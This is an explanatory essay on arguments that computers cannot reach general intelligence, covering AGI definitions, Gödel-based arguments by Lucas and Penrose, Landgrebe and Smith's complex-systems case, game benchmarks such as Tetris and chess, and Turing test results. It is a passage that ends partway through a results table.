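# Arguments that computers cannot reach general intelligence, and what Tetris and other games show

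## What is claimed, and how games came into the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches human ability across the full range of intellectual tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about whether such a machine can exist. Some argue that no computer could qualify, based on logic, the mathematics of complex systems or the role of a living body in thought. Others point to AI systems' poor performance at games and puzzles, including chess and Tetris, and infer that the systems lack something general intelligence requires.

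Most AI in use is "narrow" by comparison. Rapaport (2023) observes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that a chess program and an algebra program cannot do each other's tasks. An AGI would be a single system that does most or all of these things in a coordinated way.

### How general is "general"?

Published definitions of AGI differ enough that the same machine can qualify under one and fail under another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. According to that survey, Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Shane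 Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every computable environment. Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) is stricter still, counting an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.

Suppose that a machine outperforms people at most paid work but never manages to learn Tetris.

| Definition | Do humans meet it? | Is the machine an AGI? |
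|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: versatility of an educated adult | Educated adults do, by construction | Doubtful, since most adults pick up the game quickly |
| OpenAI: better than humans at most valuable work | Humans are the yardstick | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter: goals in all computable environments | To a small degree | A matter of degree, with Tetris one environment among infinitely many |
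| Yampolskiy: can learn whatever any agent can learn | No | No |

The last row follows from the wording, because a single learnable skill that an agent cannot learn is enough to disqualify it, and this disqualifies people too. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a fixed but random order, LeCun argues, the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. The scrambled signal contains the same information, and a learning program with no built-in assumption about which points are neighbours would do equally well with either version. Nobody has run the experiment, but there are simpler examples. People asked to find the longest route through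 a set of points, instead of the shortest, do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point left.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, since Hassabis and Musk are describing an idealised brain and Goldfeder and colleagues an actual one. An argument that no machine can learn *everything* applies to people as well, so it cannot show that machines must lack something people have. The relevant comparison is with the range of problems people can learn to handle.

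That standard is vague. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a theoretical criterion because people differ widely by education, culture and access to tools, and treats it instead as a sociological comparison. This objection matters in borderline cases, but it matters less where a machine fails at something nearly everybody can do, or where an argument purports to show that machines must always fall short.

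### Three claims that need different evidence

**The impossibility claim** is that no computer, however built, can ever be an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state it outright in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they call AGI "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. The failure of existing systems, however many there are, can't establish this claim, because it covers every possible program, including those based on ideas nobody has had yet. A single working AGI would refute it. Rapaport presses this point by distinguishing what is impossible with current mathematical techniques from what is logically impossible.

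**The method claim** is that one way of building AI cannot lead to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this claim about the systems behind chatbots in his 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, but then made that move in a game. Marcus concludes that such systems keep no reliable internal record of the board, and he calls learning the rules of chess "table stakes for AGI". His claim does not extend to all computer programs, since ordinary chess programs keep the record he finds missing, and he wants AI to return to explicit models of that sort.

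To support a method claim, a failure has to come from the method itself and not from one version of one product. It should survive larger models, better training and a change of examples. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* presents a set of failures as strong evidence that current approaches will not reach AGI unaided. It also notes that companies might fix those failures after reading about them, and says that later success on the same tasks would be no evidence at all for the opposite view. The worry about targeted fixes is reasonable, but it means that the listed tasks can no longer test the claim once they are public, and somebody has to supply new ones.

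**The timing claim** is that AGI is possible but not near. A typical version from online debate argues that very near-term AGI is unlikely because, among OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 scored 3% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 and o4-mini could not play hangman. Testing this claim requires repeated measurements, because a list of current failures doesn't show how fast the list is shrinking. Past estimates have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded AI as a field, many researchers expected human-level machines within 20 years. Sixty years later, experts in computer Go thought a program of grandmaster strength was at least ten years away, shortly before one beat a top professional.

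If the impossibility claim is true, every method claim is also true, because no method will work. The timing claim is then false, since it grants that AGI is possible, although its forecast that AGI is not near would still come true. A method claim does not imply impossibility, because a different method might succeed. Writers on games often combine these claims. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, for instance, describes a paper's proposal that a truly general player should learn an unfamiliar game in about the time a skilled human needs, perhaps tens of hours. The article calls that "far beyond current capabilities", which is a timing claim, and adds that success would probably take entirely new architectures, which is a method claim. Neither claim implies that a computer could never do it.

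### What a computer can compute

An argument about every possible computer needs an exact account of what computers do. The standard account dates from 1936 and starts from the idea of an "effective" method, such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity.

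Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Alonzo Church had independently proposed an equivalent definition using different mathematics. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "effective" is an informal notion, but every serious attempt to make the notion exact has led to the same class of functions. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop can compute the same functions, and faster hardware computes them sooner without adding new ones.

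There are problems that no program can solve. Programs can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers cannot. Some real numbers therefore have digits that no program can write out. Turing also proved that no machine can determine, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether it is provable.

The thesis is about people following rules. It does not settle whether everything a brain does amounts to following rules, so using it to prove that computers can think requires another premise. The physicist David Deutsch supplied one such premise, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though he had to assume a quantum computer. The argument for AGI is then that the brain is a finite physical system that obeys physical laws, so a computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's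 principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, it leaves open how long the simulation would take and whether anyone could find out what to put into it.

### Language models, trial and error, and tests

Recent method claims are mostly about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, essentially an enormous formula with adjustable numbers. Engineers first adjust the numbers until the formula predicts text well, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chess shows what prediction alone can do. After the moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, the reply Nc6 is so common in published games that, as Marcus notes, a system can produce it from statistics without tracking where the pieces are. By the middle of a game, most positions are new, and copying common sequences no longer helps. Researchers disagree about how far LLMs go beyond such copying. Marcus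 himself accepts one result as solid, from a study of the board game Othello that reported a model of the board inside a network.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without needing a set of correct answers. The program acts, receives a new situation and a reward, which may be negative, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In Tetris, the situation would be the stack and the falling piece, the action would be placing the piece, and the reward might be one point per completed row. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the later training of LLMs, so the same system can involve both.

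A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. To play a game, an LLM needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves, so its score depends on both the model and the harness. ARC Prize's *Side Quest* describes LLMs playing the video game Snake against one another. To play well, the models needed full coordinates, the positions of the apples and of the other snakes, and an explanation of how to read the grid. Most of them still lost track of their own snake and crashed. *Putting multimodal LLMs to the Tetris test* varied another part of the set-up, asking the models for a single action in one version and several in another.

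### Chess, Go and Tetris

Games suited early AI research because they have clear rules and a winner. Claude Shannon presented a design for a chess program in 1949, and Turing executed his own by hand in 1952, taking about half an hour per move. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, because researchers could use it as geneticists use fruit flies, studying a small, quick case to learn about intelligence in general. Sceptics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also accepted the test, and he cited the weak chess programs of the time. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Attention then moved to Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions compared with about 10<sup>47</sup> for chess, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second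 but could only play chess. People who play at that level are usually capable in other ways, and Plaat warns that spectators wrongly expect the same of machines. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that humans are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good only compared with other people.

Unlike both games, Tetris has no opponent. The board is a grid 10 squares wide and 20 high. Pieces made of four joined squares fall one at a time, in seven shapes named after the letters they resemble: I, O, T, S, Z, J and L. The player can turn a piece and slide it sideways before it lands. When all ten squares in a row are filled, the row disappears and everything above it moves down. Gaps under other pieces are hard to fill later, so the stack grows. The game ends when a new piece has no room to enter at the top.

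A Tetris board has 200 squares, so at most 50 pieces fit if the player never completes a row. Every five pieces add 20 squares, enough to fill two rows, so a player has to keep clearing two rows for every five pieces to survive. Li (2026), in *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris*, describes the game as an optimisation problem in which every move trades immediate benefit against later survival. In the classic Nintendo version, the pieces also fall faster as the game goes on, which tests reflexes as much as planning. Willis Gibson, aged 13, cleared 1,511 lines in 40 minutes and reached the point where the software stops working, according to GZERO Media's *Man er teenager beats machine*. Players had long assumed that no human could get past 290 lines.

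Another argument holds that Tetris proves AI impossible, however well any program plays. In *Playing Tetris Shows That True AI Is Impossible* (Mind Matters, 2019), Eric Holloway recorded his own brain waves while he tapped a key, played a slow game and then played a fast one. The signal was strongest in the fast game. He inferred that his conscious effort had caused the change in his brain, that conscious thought is therefore essential to human intelligence, and that computers will not display such intelligence until somebody makes them conscious, "which is most likely never". He tested whether muscle tension could explain the result by tensing his brow, and saw no similar effect. But the recordings show only that a harder game went with stronger brain waves. They do not show whether the experience caused the brain activity or the brain activity gave rise to the experience. Since no computer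 took part, they are also no evidence about what a computer needs to play Tetris or do anything else.

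## The argument from Gödel's theorem

One argument that computers cannot reach general intelligence starts from a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used it in 1961 to argue that no machine can do everything a human mind does. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

### A true sentence that a system cannot prove

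A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a computer to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove anything, including 1 = 2.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that, for any consistent formal system F that contains the basic arithmetic of whole numbers, some true arithmetical sentence has no proof in F. Gödel gave every formula a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence G that in effect means "This sentence has no proof in F".

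Suppose F proves G. The arithmetic in F is enough to check F's proofs, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. But G means that no such proof exists, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

His second theorem, which follows from the first, is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A program could work through all of F's proofs and stop if it found a contradiction. If F is consistent, the program would run for ever, but F cannot prove that it would.

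### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows.

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. With enough paper, somebody could write them down as axioms and rules. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, it has a true sentence G that it cannot prove. The machine cannot produce G as true.
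3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The human can do something that the machine cannot, so the human mind is not that machine.
5. The same steps work against every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

One reply is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas agrees that an engineer could do this, but the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. He gives the same answer to a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically, because the rule for adding them is part of a larger formal system, which has its own unprovable sentence. Alan Turing had objected that a human who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to, because anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, and he claims to have a way to find a fault in whichever one they choose.

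Step 1 can apply even to a neural network, which contains nothing resembling a list of axioms. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, cites the logician William Craig's result that, for any program that accepts certain statements, some set of axioms and rules yields the same statements and their logical consequences. But the rules may be as complicated as the program itself, which is a problem for step 3.

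### Knowing that F is consistent

Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can prove that conditional too, as Chalmers points out. The human can establish more than the machine only by also knowing that F is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

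People can know that some systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved that elementary number theory is consistent, using assumptions from outside it. But people can also be confident that a system is consistent and be wrong. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which rested on common-sense ideas about collections and turned out to be contradictory. Anyone who had applied step 3 to it would have declared its Gödel sentence true. The sentence would have been false, because it is true only if the system can't prove it, and a contradictory system can prove everything.

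Paul Benacerraf took the objection further in 1967. A person has to understand a system well to construct its Gödel sentence. If a formal system does describe human mathematical ability, it may be too complicated for any human to understand, and then nobody could carry out step 3 on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answers that other mathematicians and computers could help. Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that this help would be enough. A machine could also learn from outside sources that its own system is consistent, since Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof from the system's own resources.

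In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not exclude it. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, likewise holds that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is not a machine.

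Penrose argues that the second possibility is hard to believe. The procedure behind human mathematics would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and he says our remote ancestors gained nothing from answering those. Penrose (1996) finds it easier to believe that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he thinks no computer has. He finds it equally hard to see how AI developers could build such a procedure. But he calls its existence "a very far-fetched possibility" and says he did not argue that it was illogical, so his argument doesn't show that computers cannot reach general intelligence.

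### Penrose's "I am F"

A newer argument in Penrose's 1994 book avoids the need to understand F. The reasoner supposes that F describes his or her own mind and derives a contradiction. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof open to humans. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. My methods of proof are sound, which means that they lead only to truths. If I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that consists of F plus the statement "I am F".
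3. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains exactly those resources, so it should be able to prove the sentence.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Benacerraf's objection no longer applies, because the reasoner never has to examine and judge F's rules. The reasoner instead concludes that F is sound because he or she is confident in his or her own methods. Chalmers thinks this version avoids the obvious flaws of the earlier ones, and that its weakness lies in the reasoner's confidence.

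His objection uses a sentence H that means "I do not believe H". It applies to any reasoner who can do basic arithmetic and think about her own beliefs. If she believed H, she would also believe that she believed it, which contradicts H, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out herself, so if she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she must conclude that she does not believe H. But that conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and her beliefs are inconsistent.

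This derivation never assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so a mind that used some unknown, non-computable physics would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption, and that we should instead give up the assumption that we can know with certainty that we are sound. Whiteley (1962) had already compared Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick" in a reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel*. Whiteley's example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, while Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, but nobody infers from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

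Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the reasoner is certain only about statements that a particular program never stops. Gödel sentences can take that form, but Chalmers's H cannot. He gives the example of an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer for every program and can trust its own answers without contradiction.

This shows that such self-trust is coherent, but not that human mathematicians are entitled to it. The oracle is a poor guide to human mathematicians because Penrose stipulates that it is always right. A consistent computer could not prove that it is sound even in this limited sense. Someone who thinks that people are computers can therefore accept the restriction and still reject step 2, on the grounds that people are not entitled to be certain of their own soundness either.

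Penrose then infers that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. If so, the simulation argument for AGI would have a false premise, that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does. Chalmers replies that without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to believe that physics includes processes a computer can't simulate.

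### Machines that make mistakes

Turing anticipated much of this in a 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems, and a machine that sometimes asserts falsehoods need not correspond to one. Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines.

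Lucas answers that people make mistakes but are not fundamentally inconsistent. They try to remove contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. He also considers a machine that is built not to output any contradiction it reaches. He rejects this design as arbitrary because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another. He says a machine that corrects its errors properly is still subject to Gödel's theorem.

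A simple program shows that this last claim is too strong. The program goes through all possible programs one by one and asserts of each that it will never stop. Meanwhile it runs them all, a few steps at a time, and withdraws its assertion about any program that stops. The assertions it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. They include, for every consistent formal system, the statement that a search for a contradiction in it will never end. Gödel's method cannot produce a truth of this type that the program misses, because the method needs a formal system to work on, and any formal system that proves all the surviving assertions also proves false ones. The drawback is that nobody can tell, in general, which assertions will survive. The program is hardly intelligent, but it shows that a computer can escape the theorem by making mistakes and correcting them.

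Penrose responds to the objection that mathematicians make errors by saying that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. Individuals make mistakes, he says, but they recognise a standard of correct proof and can usually find their errors eventually. Critics cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error nobody exposed until 1890, but Penrose considers this a correctable mistake. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it.

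He nevertheless grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computers, even if the ideal they strive for is beyond computation. He finds it hard to explain how they could then come so close to that ideal. His concession is a large one for the impossibility claim, because an AGI has to match human mathematicians as they are, mistakes included.

### What the argument predicts about tests

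Lucas accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour, and even to outdo people at it. He denies that one machine could simulate every piece, but admits that the question on which it fails may be "niggling, even trivial". His argument therefore does not imply that computers must fail at any particular game or benchmark, and a program's poor score at Tetris is not evidence for it.

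A test made of Gödel sentences would not defeat every computer, because a sentence that one system cannot prove is a theorem of a stronger system, which a second computer could use. The philosopher David Boyer argued more generally that a person's lifetime output is finite, so a programmer could in principle store all of it in a machine. Lucas replied that the issue is what a person could still go on to do. But every actual test is also finite, so it cannot measure that open-ended potential.

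The argument also doesn't help anyone who wants to single out one type of AI, because Gödel's theorem does not distinguish neural networks from other programs. If Lucas were right, every alternative design would fail for the same reason. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) cites the argument, among many other considerations, to support the claim that current neural networks cannot lead to AGI at any scale, although the paper also has an appendix arguing against it. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude instead that such theorems rule out complete guarantees of security. Their survey includes Gödel's result and still assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable.

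Max Newman, a mathematician who discussed the question with Turing, thought that logic could not settle it. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a record of their discussion, he proposed investigating by experiment whether a machine can do anything radically new. He said the interesting test was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

AI systems now do a good deal of research mathematics. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems on which the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors.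 These achievements are evidence against the view that machines cannot do research mathematics. They do not contradict Gödel's theorem, because a Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system, and the theorem does not imply that a machine cannot find one.

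## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Penrose believes that the brain depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also conclude that computers cannot reach general intelligence, but without appealing to unknown physics. As materialists, they think that the mind is part of nature, but they argue that nobody can describe a human mind in mathematics that a computer could run. They presented this argument in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which had a second edition in 2025. In 2026 they restated it and answered objections.

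### No model, no program

The argument runs as follows.

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a human organism living in a natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. No program can therefore reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent, such as holding a conversation or adapting spontaneously to a new situation.
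5. So no computer can be an AGI.

Faster hardware would make no difference, because the computer would still have no adequate model to run.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A machine with thousands of parts may be complicated without being complex. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. An outside source of energy keeps them from settling down. Their behaviour depends on context, and tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. They are also non-ergodic, a term explained below.

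According to the book's definition, which Simon quotes, a model is adequate if people can use it to build or imitate a system to given requirements. It may be approximate, as long as the errors don't matter for those requirements. The equations for several bodies attracting one another generally have no exact solution, yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. But nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now. The same kind of mathematics can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another, so step 3 has to be true for building an AGI in particular.

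### One player's average and everybody's average

The formal part of the 2026 paper is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. For example, one person who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But over a long run, a single player wins about as often as he loses. One win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so he loses about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

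After 100 rounds, a player who starts with £100 and has 50 wins and 50 losses is left with about 52p. The expected wealth, averaged over every possible sequence of wins and losses, is more than £13,000. A few extremely lucky players raise the average, while almost everyone else's wealth falls towards zero.

### From ergodicity to machine learning

Developers train a program by reducing its average error on a set of examples, hoping that its error will also be low on later cases. Statistical theory supports this hope if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution, which specifies what can occur and how often.

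Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes violate this condition. The cases the program handles in use will then differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift, so good results in training and testing no longer guarantee good results in use. Since human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, they say, nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human behaviour, and the shift will always occur.

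Inferring distribution shift from non-ergodicity is a mistake, as an example shows. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Somebody draws one coin and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because the average across many runs is 50% heads, while any single run settles at 20% or 80%.

A program that trains on thousands of these runs can learn that there are two kinds of coin. When it meets a new run, it can use the early tosses to work out which kind it is dealing with. Each head makes the 80% coin four times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before, and each tail does the reverse. The best possible predictions are then:

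| Tosses so far | Probability that it is the 80% coin | Predicted chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One head | 80% | 68% |
| Two heads | 94% | 76% |
| Eight heads and two tails | 99.98% | 80% |

The new run comes from the same distribution as the training runs, so there is no distribution shift. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) develops this idea for non-ergodic processes that are mixtures of ergodic ones, using coins as an example. A network that learns to predict sequences from such processes well must also learn to adapt its predictions to each sequence.

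Distribution shift can also happen when a process is ergodic. Tossing a single coin repeatedly is an ergodic process, whatever the coin's bias, but a program trained only on 20% coins would predict the tosses of an 80% coin badly.

Landgrebe and Smith say that Peters's gamble is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. They could say the same about the coins, because the contents of the bag never change, whereas people keep meeting new kinds of situations. This is a better argument, but it is about novelty rather than ergodicity. It also shows only that a program has no guarantee of coping with something new. People have no such guarantee either, and a program without one may still do well.

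### Two theoretical objections

Some defenders of neural networks cite the universal approximation theorems. In one version, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like, though it may need a very large number of units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore approximate it.

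Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed range of inputs, while the range of situations in nature is open and shifting. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that a non-ergodic process provides one.

Their point about training is correct and is enough to show that the theorem doesn't prove AGI possible. Their doubt about a stable function is less convincing, because behaviour that depends on history can still be a fixed function of that history. In the coin example, the prediction changes with every toss, but the rule that turns past tosses into a prediction stays the same.

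The other objection is that a computer could simulate a brain. It relies on Deutsch's premise, also known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system changes over time according to the formula U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>. H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the state at the start into the state at time t. A computer that applied the formula to a brain would reproduce whatever the brain did.

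Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is unproven and that nobody could supply the inputs. A programmer would need the Hamiltonian and initial state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

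The difficulty with the inputs is a good reason not to expect anyone to build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. The remark about prediction is weaker, because people can't predict an open environment either, and a simulated brain that coped with one as well as the original would be an AGI.

They reply that they do not regard a complex system's dynamics as uncomputable once known, and that simulation could be possible in principle even though, in their view, the necessary models are unobtainable in practice. But if simulation is possible in principle, a program that would be an AGI may exist, and they are denying only that anybody can find it, which is a weaker claim than that AGI is impossible.

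### Does an AGI need a model of the mind?

Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith have set the wrong goal. An AGI has to do what a brain does, but it doesn't have to copy one. He distinguishes between simulation, which produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulation, which also reproduces the steps in between, and he thinks simulation would be enough for AGI. Since people differ in ability, a machine would only have to come within the human range.

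He also argues that a partial model may be enough. All models leave things out, including the ones people use when they think, and an animal that took in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. For example, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will never crash.

Rapaport reads Landgrebe and Smith as demanding a perfect model. This isn't quite fair, because their definition of "adequate" allows for approximation, and they describe LLMs as partial models that computers can run. But once they allow approximation, they have to show that no approximation will ever be good enough, and Rapaport finds no proof of this. He contrasts their case with the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every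 program, because one that could would lead to a contradiction. For complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith instead argue that known methods fail, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities to rule out the mathematical revolution that would be needed. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

It is also unclear why anybody would have to write the model down. Landgrebe and Smith note in an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), that training algorithms can produce models that people could not have constructed and often cannot understand. They regard such models as a special case of fitting an equation to data. That may be true, but it means that the engineers' lack of understanding does not prevent a useful model from existing.

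In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. This raises a further problem for their argument, because if brains manage without an adequate mathematical model of their surroundings, a computer might be able to as well.

They could answer that a computer has to run a mathematical model and a brain does not. That answer confuses a program with a model of the world. A thermostat's program is mathematical, but it keeps a room warm without modelling the weather.

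Simon examines how well people cope. If coping means controlling events as well as someone with an adequate model could, people don't cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can follow them too. Either way, human success gives no reason to think that intelligence is beyond computation.

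Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody could predict what a particular person will do. But an AGI would need to be an example of human-level intelligence, not a replica of some individual. Similarly, a computer can generate a realistic hurricane even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a real one will hit. Simon also gives the example of 1980s drum machines, which made music without capturing every nuance of a human drummer's rhythm.

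### Conversation as a test case

In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith applied the argument to conversation. They reasoned that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program can master dialogue, and that an AGI would have to master it. The last premise is open to dispute, and they cite two AI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who regard conversational ability as sufficient for AGI but not necessary. But if an AGI has to match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, it has to be able to hold a conversation, although it need not pass for human.

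They gave three reasons why no machine could learn to do so:

- Dialogue does not satisfy the assumptions of any known type of mathematical model. Many models of processes over time assume that the next step depends only on the present state. But Mary's seventh remark may send Jack back to her third, and remind him of an experience that she knows nothing about.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough training data.
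- Much of the meaning is implicit. In "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", a reader needs to know something about fish to tell which one was quick.

Landgrebe and Smith had plenty of evidence for their view in the chatbots of the time, which gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, an early LLM, answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that most people would quickly sense that something was wrong with a machine's conversation.

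Researchers have since tested this under controlled conditions, using a procedure that Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online participants. Each judge talked to both partners at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Some of the LLMs received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with some background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human this often:

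| System | Online participants | Students | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
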